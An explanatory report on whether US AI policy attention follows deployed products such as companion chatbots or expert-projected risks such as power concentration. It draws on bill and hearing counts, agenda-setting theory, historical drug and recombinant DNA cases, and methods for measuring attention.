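# Does AI policy attention follow deployed products rather than projected risks?

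## What does it mean for policy attention to follow products?

Policy attention is the share of a government's limited time and output that goes to a given problem. It shows in the hearings legislators hold, the bills and laws they write, the guidance agencies issue and the money the government spends. Some of the problems that artificial intelligence (AI) poses for governments arise from systems that millions of people already use, while others are harms that specialists expect in years to come. Officials cannot work on all of them. One account is that they attend to products already in use and leave forecast harms for later.

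Events in the United States make this account somewhat plausible. Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, were the most active area of state AI regulation in 2026, with more than 100 bills, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026). By contrast, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 proposed and enacted federal AI documents and found only 21 that mention AI-driven concentration of power and one that sets out detailed measures against it. Yet the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) placed this risk among the five most severe of 24. They estimated an 18% chance that it would lead to catastrophe by 2030 (more than a million deaths, for instance,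 or comparable damage to democratic institutions) if governments and companies add no new safeguards.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, partly because it compares state bills with federal documents, and a state legislator has few tools against a national or global concentration of power. Whether chatbots rank first also depends on who sorts the bills. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), which relies on a tracker kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures, reports 188 bills on deepfakes (fake but realistic images, audio or video) and 22 on chatbots. Federal documents also address some of what experts fear. Competitive dynamics, the race between developers that tempts them to release unsafe systems, is mentioned in 251 of the 684 documents and scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, against 3.47 for power concentration.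 Finally, Hung and colleagues took their documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. AGORA typically leaves out laws of general application, including competition law, the usual American remedy for concentrated economic power.

### Terms

The policy agenda is the set of problems that officials are seriously considering at a given time, and it is always short. According to *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011), officials who focus on one issue have to ignore 99 others. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) lists the ordinary reasons: limited staff and money, urgent requests, political disagreement, and outside shocks. A problem is either on the agenda or off it, but the problems on it get different amounts of attention, and one can take up most of a committee's year.

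In this report, policy attention means only the government's attention, and salience means how prominent a problem is in the news or in the public's mind. Cairney defines agenda setting as the study of public, media and government attention together. It is safer to separate them when asking what moves governments, because if policy attention included news coverage, the claim that it follows the news would be partly true by definition.

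A deployed product is an AI system that the public or organisations already use. It does not have to be for sale, so a free image generator counts, as does software that a welfare office uses to screen applications. Monetization, or earning revenue from an AI product, is a further step. A chatbot can gather millions of users before it earns anything. Once it earns revenue, it has paying customers and competitors, and the firm behind it has a direct interest in how legislators write the rules.

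A projected risk is a harm that experts expect from AI but that has not yet occurred, or has not occurred at the scale they fear. Power concentration is of the second kind, because a handful of firms already own the most capable systems and the risk that experts rate so highly is a much greater concentration. The 18% figure is an average of the experts' subjective probabilities and may be too high or too low, so officials who discount it are not necessarily ignoring a known fact.

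### The stages at which attention shows

In the United States, a problem usually becomes visible first in a hearing, where a legislative committee questions witnesses in public. A hearing is easy to hold and commits nobody to anything. Next comes a bill, a proposed law that a single legislator can introduce with little support. It becomes law when both chambers pass it (Nebraska has only one) and the president or governor signs it, or when legislators override a veto. Agencies then write regulations that turn the law's general terms into specific duties, and they often add nonbinding guidance. Enforcement depends on whether the budget provides the staff. Governments can skip or reverse these steps. For example, an agency can apply an old law to a new product without a hearing, and a legislature can fund research on a problem years before regulating it.

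Far fewer AI bills are enacted than introduced. State legislators introduced 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 145, or 12%, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. That low rate is not specific to AI, since on average under 15% of all state bills become law. MultiState, which tracks legislation for clients, counts broadly, including bills on task forces, self-driving vehicles and facial recognition.

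How much attention a state appears to pay to a problem can depend on which stage of lawmaking we count. *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026) reported in August that the Massachusetts Senate had not acted on deepfake bills from the House, while 29 other states had passed rules on AI in political advertising. Massachusetts therefore appears to have paid attention to the problem if we count bills, but not if we count laws.

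Laws can also take effect long after they pass. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, but only those of New York, California and Hawaii were in force. The other nine take effect in 2027. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) lists a chatbot bill that had cleared a second reading with an effective date of July 1, 3000, a kind of placeholder that keeps a bill open for further negotiation. At the federal level, Hung and colleagues found that enacted measures had taken up to 664 days to go from proposal to law. The measure that took 664 days was a research fellowship at the National Weather Service, which was far from the most contested item in AI policy.

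Part of the explanation is that different people are involved at different stages. In the research that Signé reviews, many groups take part while a problem is reaching the agenda, only those with formal authority take part in the decision, and participation widens again when agencies carry it out. Vetoes and party numbers matter most at the decision stage. News coverage could therefore prompt hearings while lobbying decides which bills pass, so an account of what attention follows at one stage may not hold at another.

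### Five claims about what attention follows

The claim closest to this report's title is that policy attention follows use. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* describes lawmakers seeking guardrails as chatbots went from experiments to a routine part of consumer apps, customer service and education. Conversely, Hung and colleagues suspect that the slow adoption of AI by hotels and restaurants lowers the perceived need for rules and so draws less regulatory attention to the sector.

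Legislators may instead react to what they read and hear. A focusing event, a sudden and visible harm or revelation, can draw their attention to a problem when years of ordinary use did not. The chatbot bills fit this account well. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 13 lawsuits over chatbots, most by parents whose children had harmed themselves or tried to, and found that the bills closely mirror the court complaints about designs that foster emotional dependency and the lack of age checks and parental controls. The timing also fits. ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, came out in November 2022, but the Forum dates legislators' interest in chatbots to 2025. Use alone does not explain a gap of more than two years, unless the relevant use is companionship, which may have grown later.

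Commercial money is harder to pin down as a cause because it can either raise or lower policy attention. A product that earns revenue creates customers who complain to their representatives and rivals who would welcome a rule that hurts the market leader. It also creates a firm that would prefer no rule, or one it drafted itself. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reported that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules that would exempt some of their key products. Such efforts influence the content of a law whose subject is already on the agenda. Signé describes a stronger form of influence, from work by Khanal and colleagues in 2025, in which the largest firms also steer officials towards some problems and away from others. Anyone who claims that commercial money drives policy attention has to say beforehand whether revenue should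 raise or lower attention to a given risk, because otherwise any outcome would fit the claim.

A fourth possibility is that officials listen to experts, so policy attention follows experts' estimates of future harm. Some cases support this. In 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, California and New York became the first states to enact transparency laws on the catastrophic risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These laws are anticipatory, meaning that the states adopted them before the harm they address had occurred. But news coverage may influence expert opinion. Saeri and colleagues found that overreliance on AI ranked eighth when experts named their top concerns but twentieth when specialists scored severity, and they mention salience as a possible reason. If the same headlines influence both experts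 and legislators, the two groups can agree without either having followed the other.

The remaining claim is that attention follows demonstrated capability, meaning what developers or testers have shown an AI system can do, whether or not the system is on sale. For example, a test might show that an unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks. The model has no customers or revenue and has hurt nobody, so neither use nor money gives legislators a reason to act. The result is not a forecast either, since the ability already exists. If officials respond anyway, capability explains the response better than products do.

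| What attention follows | When it should rise | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | After many people or organisations adopt a product | Heavy attention to a system with few users, or none to a very popular one |
| News coverage | Soon after a scandal or a run of stories, with a fall when reporters move on | Years of steady work on a problem that the press rarely covers |
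| Commercial money | As revenue and lobbying grow, in the direction stated beforehand | Attention to a problem before any firm stands to gain or lose by it |
| Expert estimates of risk | Before the harm, roughly in line with experts' rankings | A risk that experts rate as severe and that stays off the agenda for years |
| Demonstrated capability | After a test or demonstration, with or without a product | No response until the capability reaches the market |

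The case of companion chatbots doesn't show which of these claims is right, because the chatbots had users, headlines and revenue all at once. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* reports that states passed 67 deepfake laws that year, and it expected chatbots and children's safety to be the focus of 2026. That shift is similarly ambiguous, because it could reflect changes in use or in news coverage. The informative cases are those where the possible causes do not occur together, such as a popular product with no scandal, or a dangerous test result that only specialists noticed.

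### What attention follows and what it should follow

All five claims are descriptive, so records of hearings, bills and spending can support or undermine them. Whether attention ought to follow products is an evaluative question that such records can't settle. The same kind of legislation has drawn opposite judgments. *More than 1000 AI bills later*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that it made economic sense for states to target uses of AI whose harms people already understand, such as fraud and misleading advertising. The Future of Privacy Forum describes most of the safety measures in chatbot bills as reactive. Many require a chatbot to offer crisis resources once a user expresses distress, and none requires it to end a risky conversation automatically. The Free State Foundation, which wants lighter rules, thinks legislators have acted too soon even on products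 already in use, before anyone could study the costs and benefits.

These writers disagree less about what legislators did than about how much anyone can know in advance and how serious the consequences of being wrong would be. Waiting is easier to justify when courts can compensate a harm afterwards than when nobody can reverse it. Hung and colleagues warn that limited coverage of a risk in AI documents does not show that it lacks rules, because general laws, state measures or private standards may already apply.

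### When the product is also the risk

Deployed products and projected risks often involve the same AI systems. A frontier model that helps with homework may also be one whose misuse experts fear. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single model can enable cyberattacks, generate disinformation and speed up weapons development. Companion chatbots are also hard to separate from other AI services. IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate* notes that people often use all-purpose services such as ChatGPT in companion-like ways. Some bills define a chatbot by its ability to hold a conversation, and the Future of Privacy Forum observes that such definitions may cover general-purpose assistants.

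A bill that legislators wrote with lonely teenagers in mind may place duties on the developer of a frontier model. If we classify policy by the system it covers, the bill counts as attention to frontier AI, but if we classify it by harm, the bill counts only as attention to self-harm among minors. Harm is the better basis because policy attention is attention to a problem, and this bill does not address weapons or cyberattacks.

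Even then, some risks fit both the use claim and the expert claim. The experts rank false information among the five most severe risks, and chatbots in daily use already produce it, so legislative attention to it would be consistent with both claims. Power concentration separates them better, because experts rate it highly and no single consumer product causes it. Its near absence from federal AI documents is therefore stronger evidence against the expert claim than sparse coverage of false information would be.

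## What does research on political agendas predict for a new technology?

Economists and political scientists developed the main theories of political agendas between the 1960s and the 1990s, with highways, pollution and nuclear reactors in mind. None of the theories concerns AI, but each describes a mechanism with implications for how governments will treat a new technology. They differ on whether attention lasts, and most deal more with past harms than with possible future ones.

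### Rising and fading interest

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs argued that public interest in a domestic problem usually passes through five stages, and that these changes in interest have little to do with changes in the problem. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition alarms some experts, but most people ignore it. Then a dramatic series of events brings "alarmed discovery", along with confidence that the government can solve the problem quickly. Next, people realise how much a solution would require, including sacrifices by those who benefit from the current situation. Interest then declines as some people become discouraged, others feel threatened and others get bored, and by then a newer problem is usually competing for attention. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals of interest.

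Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle. They usually hurt a minority much more than the majority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. Self-harm linked to companion chatbots fits well, because it affects a small share of users, many other people enjoy the product, and the novelty will wear off. If Downs is right, the chatbot bills of 2026 belong to the stage of alarm, and interest should fall as people discover, for example, that age checks inconvenience adults too.

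The cycle is harder to apply to projected risks. Downs's pre-problem stage covers conditions that already exist, which he thought were usually worst before the public noticed them. A catastrophe that has not occurred has no victims to discover. It would also hurt the majority, so it fails his first condition, that a problem mainly hurts a minority.

Downs wrote from his own impressions, and he was describing salience more than policy attention. In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) noted that he didn't make clear whether the government acts before or after people realise the costs. The order matters because if the government acts first, agencies and programmes already exist by the time interest falls. Peters and Hogwood recorded 2,071 cases in which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every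 policy area had a clear peak decade for this activity, usually during or just after the peak of public concern. In five areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

Their counts support that last result only partly. Education peaked in the final decade of the data, so it has no later period to compare. Housing, which is not among the five, peaked in the 1940s and had fewer changes per year afterwards than before. Transportation fell from about 2.2 changes a year before its peak decade to 1.8 after it. Defense, international affairs and welfare show a lasting increase, although the Cold War would probably have kept the number of changes high in the first two anyway.

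### Windows of opportunity

John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on federal health and transportation policy in the late 1970s to learn why they took up a problem in one year and not another. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he explains this with three "streams" that run largely independently of each other. The problem stream contains the conditions competing for officials' attention, which officials learn about from statistics, focusing events and the results of existing programmes. The policy stream contains proposals that specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups develop, often for years and without a crisis to prompt them. The politics stream consists of elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups.

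A policy window opens when something in the problem or politics stream makes change possible for a short time. Policy entrepreneurs, Kingdon's term for people who invest their own time and money in a proposal, then try to present it as the solution to the current problem. If nobody has a workable proposal ready, the window usually closes before anyone can write one.

A harmful AI product may therefore determine when a law passes but not what it contains. The text may come from an earlier proposal written for a different reason. A policy window can also open after an election, without any harm having occurred, so Kingdon's theory leaves room for anticipatory rules if specialists have already drafted them.

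The theory is popular partly because it is flexible. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that apply it, but they repeat an earlier review's complaint that researchers use the same terms without agreeing on definitions. A policy window is easy to identify after a law has passed, so a real prediction about AI would have to specify in advance which kinds of events open one.

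Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that is harmful or suggests greater harm could follow. The harm must fall on a particular place or group, and officials and the public must learn of the event at about the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that disasters of similar severity had different effects on policy. Earthquakes led to more debate about prevention than hurricanes did. He attributed this to the scientists and engineers who pressed for better policy after each earthquake, because no comparable group did so after hurricanes.

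A teenager's death after long conversations with a chatbot meets Birkland's definition once a lawsuit makes it public. The definition excludes a gradual concentration of power in a few AI companies because people would not all learn of it at once, which might help explain why Hung and colleagues found that risk in so few federal documents. Events that only suggest a greater harm also qualify, so a demonstrated capability could influence legislators in the same way as an accident.

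### Long calm and sudden bursts

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy on an issue can stay the same for decades and then change quickly, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. They followed eight issues through the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, tobacco and car safety. Top officials can consider only a few issues at once, so they leave the rest to specialised committees and agencies, where the affected industry often has the most influence. This arrangement lasts as long as people view the industry favourably. When that view changes, opponents take the issue to other committees, courts or levels of government, and each success encourages more people to join them.

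*The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) describes how American attitudes to nuclear power changed. In the 1950s Americans expected it to make electricity almost free, and the industry and sympathetic officials used that enthusiasm to build institutions that favoured nuclear power. Two decades later much of the public thought it dangerous. A technology can therefore receive two bursts of policy attention, one from officials who want to promote it and another from those who want to control it. Promotion can begin well before the product is available. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened in 1957. Early government attention to AI is therefore not enough to show that officials are responding to warnings about projected risks, because they may be trying to speed up the technology's development.

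Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, turned the theory into a statistical prediction. Officials do not respond to a signal that they have not noticed, and even when they notice it, they have to get others to agree. The paper expresses this as

$$R = \beta S - C$$

where $R$ is the change in policy, $S$ is the strength of the signal from the outside world, $\beta$ is the benefit of responding to it, and $C$ is the cost of acting. Nothing happens until the benefit exceeds the cost. The authors compare this to friction between the plates of the earth's crust, which hold together while pressure builds and then slip suddenly. Their example is Social Security, the federal pension system. Congress made only two minor adjustments to it between 1939 and 1950, despite hearings, commissions and appeals from two presidents, and then raised benefits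 by 77% at once.

A small invented example shows what friction does to the record of policy changes. Suppose that pressure for change grows by one unit a year. A legislature that acts whenever the pressure reaches five units will, over ten years, make no change in eight years and a change of five in the other two. If it waits until the pressure reaches ten, it will make no change in nine years and a change of ten in the last. The total change is the same, but the second record is more extreme. Kurtosis measures the difference:

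$$k = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2\right)^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the change in year $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average change and $n$ is the number of years. The fourth power gives the largest changes most of the weight. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. The first legislature's changes have a kurtosis of 3.25, and the second's have a kurtosis of 8.1. On a graph of real policy changes, high kurtosis appears as a tall central peak of many tiny changes and fat tails with more huge changes than a bell curve would contain.

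Jones and colleagues calculated kurtosis for elections, share prices and several kinds of government output, mostly from the decades after 1945. They expected kurtosis to be higher where decisions were harder to reach.

| Changes in | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Votes for the House of Representatives | 3.67 |
| Share prices (Dow Jones average) | 7.63 |
| Presidents' executive orders, by topic | 9.75 |
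| *New York Times* stories, by topic | 10.18 |
| Laws enacted, by topic | 23.81 |
| Senate hearings, by topic | 28.42 |
| House hearings, by topic | 29.28 |
| Federal budget authority, by category | 85.29 |

All the kurtosis values exceed 3, and budgets are far more extreme than news or elections, as the theory implies. The order within the table is less convincing, because hearings have higher kurtosis than laws even though a hearing is much easier to hold than a law is to pass. The paper warns that a few extreme values can dominate the measure, so it leaves out changes of more than 1,000%. Later researchers mostly used L-kurtosis, which relies on the ranking of the values instead of their fourth powers, but Workman and Thomas (2024) report that the best measure of fat tails in budgets is again disputed. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues,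 2009) gives better support for the idea that friction grows at later stages. It found this pattern in Belgium and Denmark as well as the United States, so it is not just a product of the American separation of powers.

For AI, the theory implies that governments will do too little for a long time and then a great deal at once. It can't be used to predict when this will happen or which risk will get the attention. It is also hard to test on a new subject. An increase from two AI bills to 40 in a legislature, or 1,900%, looks like a burst even though no long period of little activity came before it.

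### The press and organised groups

All these theories give the news some part in raising attention. The classic evidence comes from a 1972 article by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues of the 1968 presidential campaign. The answers closely matched the emphasis of the news that reached the town. McCombs's later review of the field, *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, reports that most comparisons between how issues rank in the news and how the public ranks them give correlations of at least 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

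The press has the most influence over which topics people consider important when they think a topic matters to them but feel unsure about it. In one set of results McCombs gives, the correlation for newspapers rose from 0.29 among people with little need for guidance to 0.68 among those with a great deal. The press should therefore have unusual influence over how important people consider a new technology, at least until they know the products well. The public may depend on the news for longer when it comes to projected risks, because nobody has first-hand experience of them.

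However, the Chapel Hill study was about voters, and officials may not respond in the same way. Policy work can also lead to news coverage. Jones and colleagues decided against treating coverage as a cause of policy because reporters often cover a subject when officials are already working on it. If stories and bills about chatbots increase together, researchers have to check which began increasing first.

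Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups with much at stake per member tend to organise better to put pressure on officials than large groups with little at stake per member, even when the totals are equal. Suppose an AI rule would cost five companies $100 million each and save 100 million users $5 each, so that each side has $500 million at stake. A $10 million lobbying campaign is worthwhile for any one of the companies, even if the other four contribute nothing. A user has little reason to spend an afternoon on a $5 saving, especially since she will get it anyway if other people do the work.

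Olson's reasoning also helps explain why parents who have lost a child are more active than ordinary users of companion chatbots. The parents are few, and their loss is enormous. By the same reasoning, people who would benefit from preventing a global catastrophe are harder to organize, because they include almost everyone and some of them are not yet born. Wealthy donors can still pay for advocacy on their behalf.

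Olson's theory also predicts weak resistance to regulation before a technology earns revenue, because no company yet has $100 million to lose from a rule. But there are also few customers to ask for protection, so rules may be easiest to pass when hardly anyone wants them.

### Fading interest and lasting institutions

Downs expects public interest to fade, whereas Baumgartner and Jones argue that a short burst can affect policy for decades. Both can be right if interest fades but the institutions remain, and Downs wrote that institutions created during the period of interest "almost always persist". His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the federal government had set up to fight poverty. Congress abolished the office's successor in 1981, which weakens the example, but two of the office's best-known programmes, Head Start for young children and Job Corps for unemployed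 young people, survived in other departments. Peters and Hogwood call this kind of replacement "succession", and found it was much more common after an initial burst. In commerce, successions rose from 38% of all organisational changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s.

Researchers disagree about how much institutions matter once public attention has faded. Downs describes programmes that continue with too little money while the problem stays largely unsolved. Baumgartner and Jones argue that a new agency or committee can change, for a generation, who has influence over an issue. For companion chatbots, the way to find out is to check, some years after the headlines stop, whether regulators still have staff assigned to the products and whether companies still file the reports the laws require.

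Baumgartner and Jones also disagree with Olson to some extent. Their book is about how the nuclear, pesticide and tobacco industries could lose despite having every advantage he describes. Olson's theory may work better in calm periods, when few people outside the industry are watching.

### Two drug disasters

American drug law is a useful test because it changed abruptly twice, each time after a disaster. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 prohibited false labels but did not require companies to test a drug for safety before selling it. A bill to replace the act reached Congress in 1933 and stalled. In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, made with diethylene glycol, a poison. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because its name, "elixir",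 falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In June 1938 Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to provide evidence of a drug's safety before selling it.

This is close to what Kingdon and Birkland would predict. A bill was pending, and a sudden event got it passed. The use of untested medicines explains little by itself, because Americans had taken them for decades without such a rule.

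The thalidomide case is stranger, because Congress tightened drug regulation after a disaster involving a drug that never went on general sale in the United States. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly about high prices, and by mid-1962 other senators had weakened his bill considerably. Thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company had sold since 1957, caused severe malformations in roughly 10,000 babies around the world. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept it off the American market by refusing to approve it without better evidence of safety, although its would-be American seller gave it to doctors for trials. The *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962, and in October Congress passed amendments that required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

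Thalidomide did work as a sedative, however, and the 1938 law had kept it off the American market, so the disaster gave little reason for the most important new requirement. Kingdon's theory explains the mismatch, since Kefauver's allies had their proposal ready and the scandal gave them a chance to pass it. Olson's theory may explain why Congress dropped Kefauver's idea of making companies license their patents to competitors, which would have cost those companies a lot of money.

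The case also shows that a legislature can respond to a product that few of its own citizens have used. Most of the victims were abroad, and American legislators acted on what could have happened at home. Both laws fit Baumgartner and Jones better than a simple reading of Downs, because the FDA still reviews new drugs for safety and effectiveness long after the public lost interest in the disasters. But we know these cases because laws followed, and disasters that led to no laws are easier to forget.

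### Recombinant DNA before there were products

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the altered bacteria might escape and spread. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer demonstrated a simple way to copy foreign genes in bacteria. In a letter published in 1974, Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider writing guidelines.

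About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger. In June 1976, the NIH issued guidelines that prohibited some experiments and specified laboratory safeguards for others. The FDA did not approve the first medicine made with the technique, human insulin, until 1982.

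Nobody had been hurt and nobody had anything to sell, so neither a disaster nor product use can explain the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA. Expert concern alone is not enough of an explanation, because experts are often concerned without getting rules. One difference is that the NIH could act without Congress, since it paid for much of the research and could attach conditions to its grants. In 1977 and 1978 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA, many of which would have extended the rules to private laboratories, and none passed. The hazard and many of the experts were the same, so the greater friction in Congress is a good explanation for the different outcomes. Another is that by then many scientists thought the danger was smaller than they had feared and lobbied against the bills.

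Opposition to the guidelines themselves was weak, as Olson would expect. Boyer and a partner had founded Genentech, the first major company in the field, two months before the guidelines came out. The rules would mostly burden molecular biologists, whose leaders had asked for them. The biologists also had reason to fear stricter rules. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, temporarily halted the riskier experiments.

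The experts' request was also unusually practical. They were warning about a technique that Cohen and Boyer had already shown to work, so they could list the experiments that worried them. The safeguards were familiar because microbiologists had long used special cabinets and sealed rooms to handle dangerous germs. In Kingdon's terms, a solution was available before the public had heard of the problem.

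Few of these conditions hold for frontier AI models. Private companies pay for most of the development, so no public funder can control it through grants, and the companies already have large revenues to protect. The 2025 state laws on catastrophic risk therefore need a different explanation, because they had to pass legislatures after companies had begun making money from the models. The NIH had adopted the recombinant DNA guidelines without a vote in Congress and could loosen them the same way. It began doing so in the late 1970s, as experiments continued without the feared accidents.

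## How can attention and its causes be measured?

To test these theories on AI, researchers need a record of what officials worked on in each period and separate records of what may have prompted that work. Political scientists have kept records of US officials' work for decades, but most of these series stop just before AI became a major subject in Congress.

### Hearings

Baumgartner and Jones used hearings and magazine articles to trace the issues in their 1993 book. In *Studying Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson describe how this work grew into the Policy Agendas Project, which sorts hearings, bills, laws and budgets into a single list of topics. Its hearings dataset goes back to 1946. The Comparative Agendas Project, an international network, distributes the data. According to its *Datasets* page, the posted version has 103,077 records and ends in 2021, a year before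 ChatGPT came out.

Coders assign each hearing to exactly one topic, and none of the topics is AI. *CAP Topics* by Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2025) lists 21 major topics and 220 subtopics, and the nearest is "Computers". A hearing on AI-generated child abuse images would probably go under child abuse, one on cloned voices under fraud, and one on AI and music under copyright. Researchers who want to count AI hearings over time therefore have to search the short description of each hearing, and they will miss a banking hearing that spent an hour on AI if the description doesn't mention it.

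Some hearings are missing from the data because they remain unpublished. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2023), in *Congressional Hearings Data Codebook*, estimate that there are 5,000 to 10,000 of these. The problem is worst for the House between the late 1950s and early 1970s, but it still affects recent years slightly. Defense is one of the topics with the largest share of unpublished hearings, so the data may understate attention to military AI.

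Searching full transcripts can turn up discussions of AI in hearings on other subjects. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gathers records of 32,697 hearings held between January 1997 and January 2024, with transcripts for 32,435 of them, averaging more than 33,000 words each. But committees don't have to publish transcripts, and those that do can take years. Hiray and colleagues found no transcripts for 2021 or 2022, and only a few for 2023, from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles consumer protection and communications. A count of AI mentions in that committee's transcripts would therefore show little activity in the period when ChatGPT became popular.

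*C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025) divided the transcripts of 16,130 hearings into 3.3 million separate remarks and used a language model to label questions and answers. The labels let researchers count questions alone. A count of all words would treat a witness's warning about a catastrophe as congressional attention even if the witness was then asked only about jobs. The labels were 87% accurate when compared with human labels, although the model did worse on questions, with 291 of 379 correct. C-QUERI uses transcripts available by April 2022, so it also ends before ChatGPT. Researchers studying later hearings have to compile their own lists from committee calendars.

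### Laws, bills and other documents

The Comparative Agendas Project also has topic codes for 463,929 congressional bills, but that series ends in 2016. AGORA is more recent and covers only AI. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, restricts the archive to legal and policy documents, such as statutes, agency rules and technical standards, that deal "directly and substantively" with how people build, release or use AI. Screeners exclude a bill that mentions AI only in its introductory findings, but include a law on driverless cars or synthetic media even if it never uses the words "artificial intelligence".

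AGORA excludes general laws in many areas besides competition law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, forbids employers to discriminate by race, whether a manager or a computer program rejects the applicant. The act isn't in AGORA, but a federal guidance document that applied it to AI would be. The same is true of securities law and negligence law. General laws like these govern many AI disputes. *Visible to the Court* (2026) found that the number of federal court opinions involving AI had more than doubled since 2023, and that judges mostly decided the disputes under existing legal doctrines.

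A document in AGORA is also not always a whole law, because the staff divide long laws into sections. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* counts 147 documents from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 36 come from 19 laws. The other 111 come from the annual defense authorization acts, of which Congress passed five in that period, so the 147 documents represent about two dozen laws. The second part of the analysis mistakenly describes them as "147 AI-related laws".

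One of the 147 is a section ordering a pilot program to improve the logistics of refuelling aircraft in flight. A simple count gives it the same weight as a major statute devoted to AI. Researchers can partly correct for this by weighting documents by length, penalties or funding, or by using Hung and colleagues' measure of depth. All of these methods involve judgment, since a one-sentence ban, for example, can matter far more than 40 pages of instructions for a study.

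AGORA also changes over time. In July 2024 it had 168 fully annotated documents, 140 of them from federal laws and regulations, because the staff had started with measures the federal government had already adopted. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) had reached version 1.30.0 by June 2026. If the share of documents about a risk differs between two versions, Congress may have changed its priorities, or the staff may have added a different kind of document. The labels also contain some error. When separate teams labelled the same 21 documents, agreement averaged 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but was only 0.43 for the least consistent label.

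### Attention as a share

A count of documents needs a denominator, because governments now produce far more AI documents than they did a few years ago. The attention share of a risk is

$$A_{r,t} = \frac{n_{r,t}}{n_t}$$

where $n_{r,t}$ is the number of AI documents from period $t$ that address risk $r$, and $n_t$ is the number of all AI documents from that period. If we treat the six years that Hung and colleagues studied as a single period, power concentration has a share of 21/684, or 3.1%, and competitive dynamics has a share of 251/684, or 36.7%. The shares of all risks can add up to more than 100% because one document can address several.

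Counts and shares can move in opposite directions. Suppose a legislature writes 50 AI documents one year, 10 of them on deepfakes, and 150 the next year, 15 of them on deepfakes. The count has risen by half, but the share has fallen from 20% to 10%. For hearings, Jones and colleagues recommend percentages, partly because the proportion of unpublished hearings varies over time. But a burst of chatbot bills will lower the share for power concentration even if legislators do as much about it as before, so it is best to look at both figures. Comparing attention to AI with attention to health or taxes requires a third figure, AI documents as a share of all documents.

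Researchers can't reliably use short time periods when there are few documents to count. Twenty-one documents on power concentration over six years average fewer than two per half-year, so a single extra bill could raise that risk's share by more than half. Data this sparse are better for comparing risks than for following one risk over time.

The numerator also depends on the search terms researchers use to find documents, because vocabulary changes. For the AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, the McKinsey Global Institute searched the record of debates in Congress for the exact phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", but not the abbreviation "AI". That was reasonable when most speakers used the full term, but the same search today would miss anyone who says only "AI" or "chatbot". The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, so a search for it misses any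 earlier concern about fake videos.

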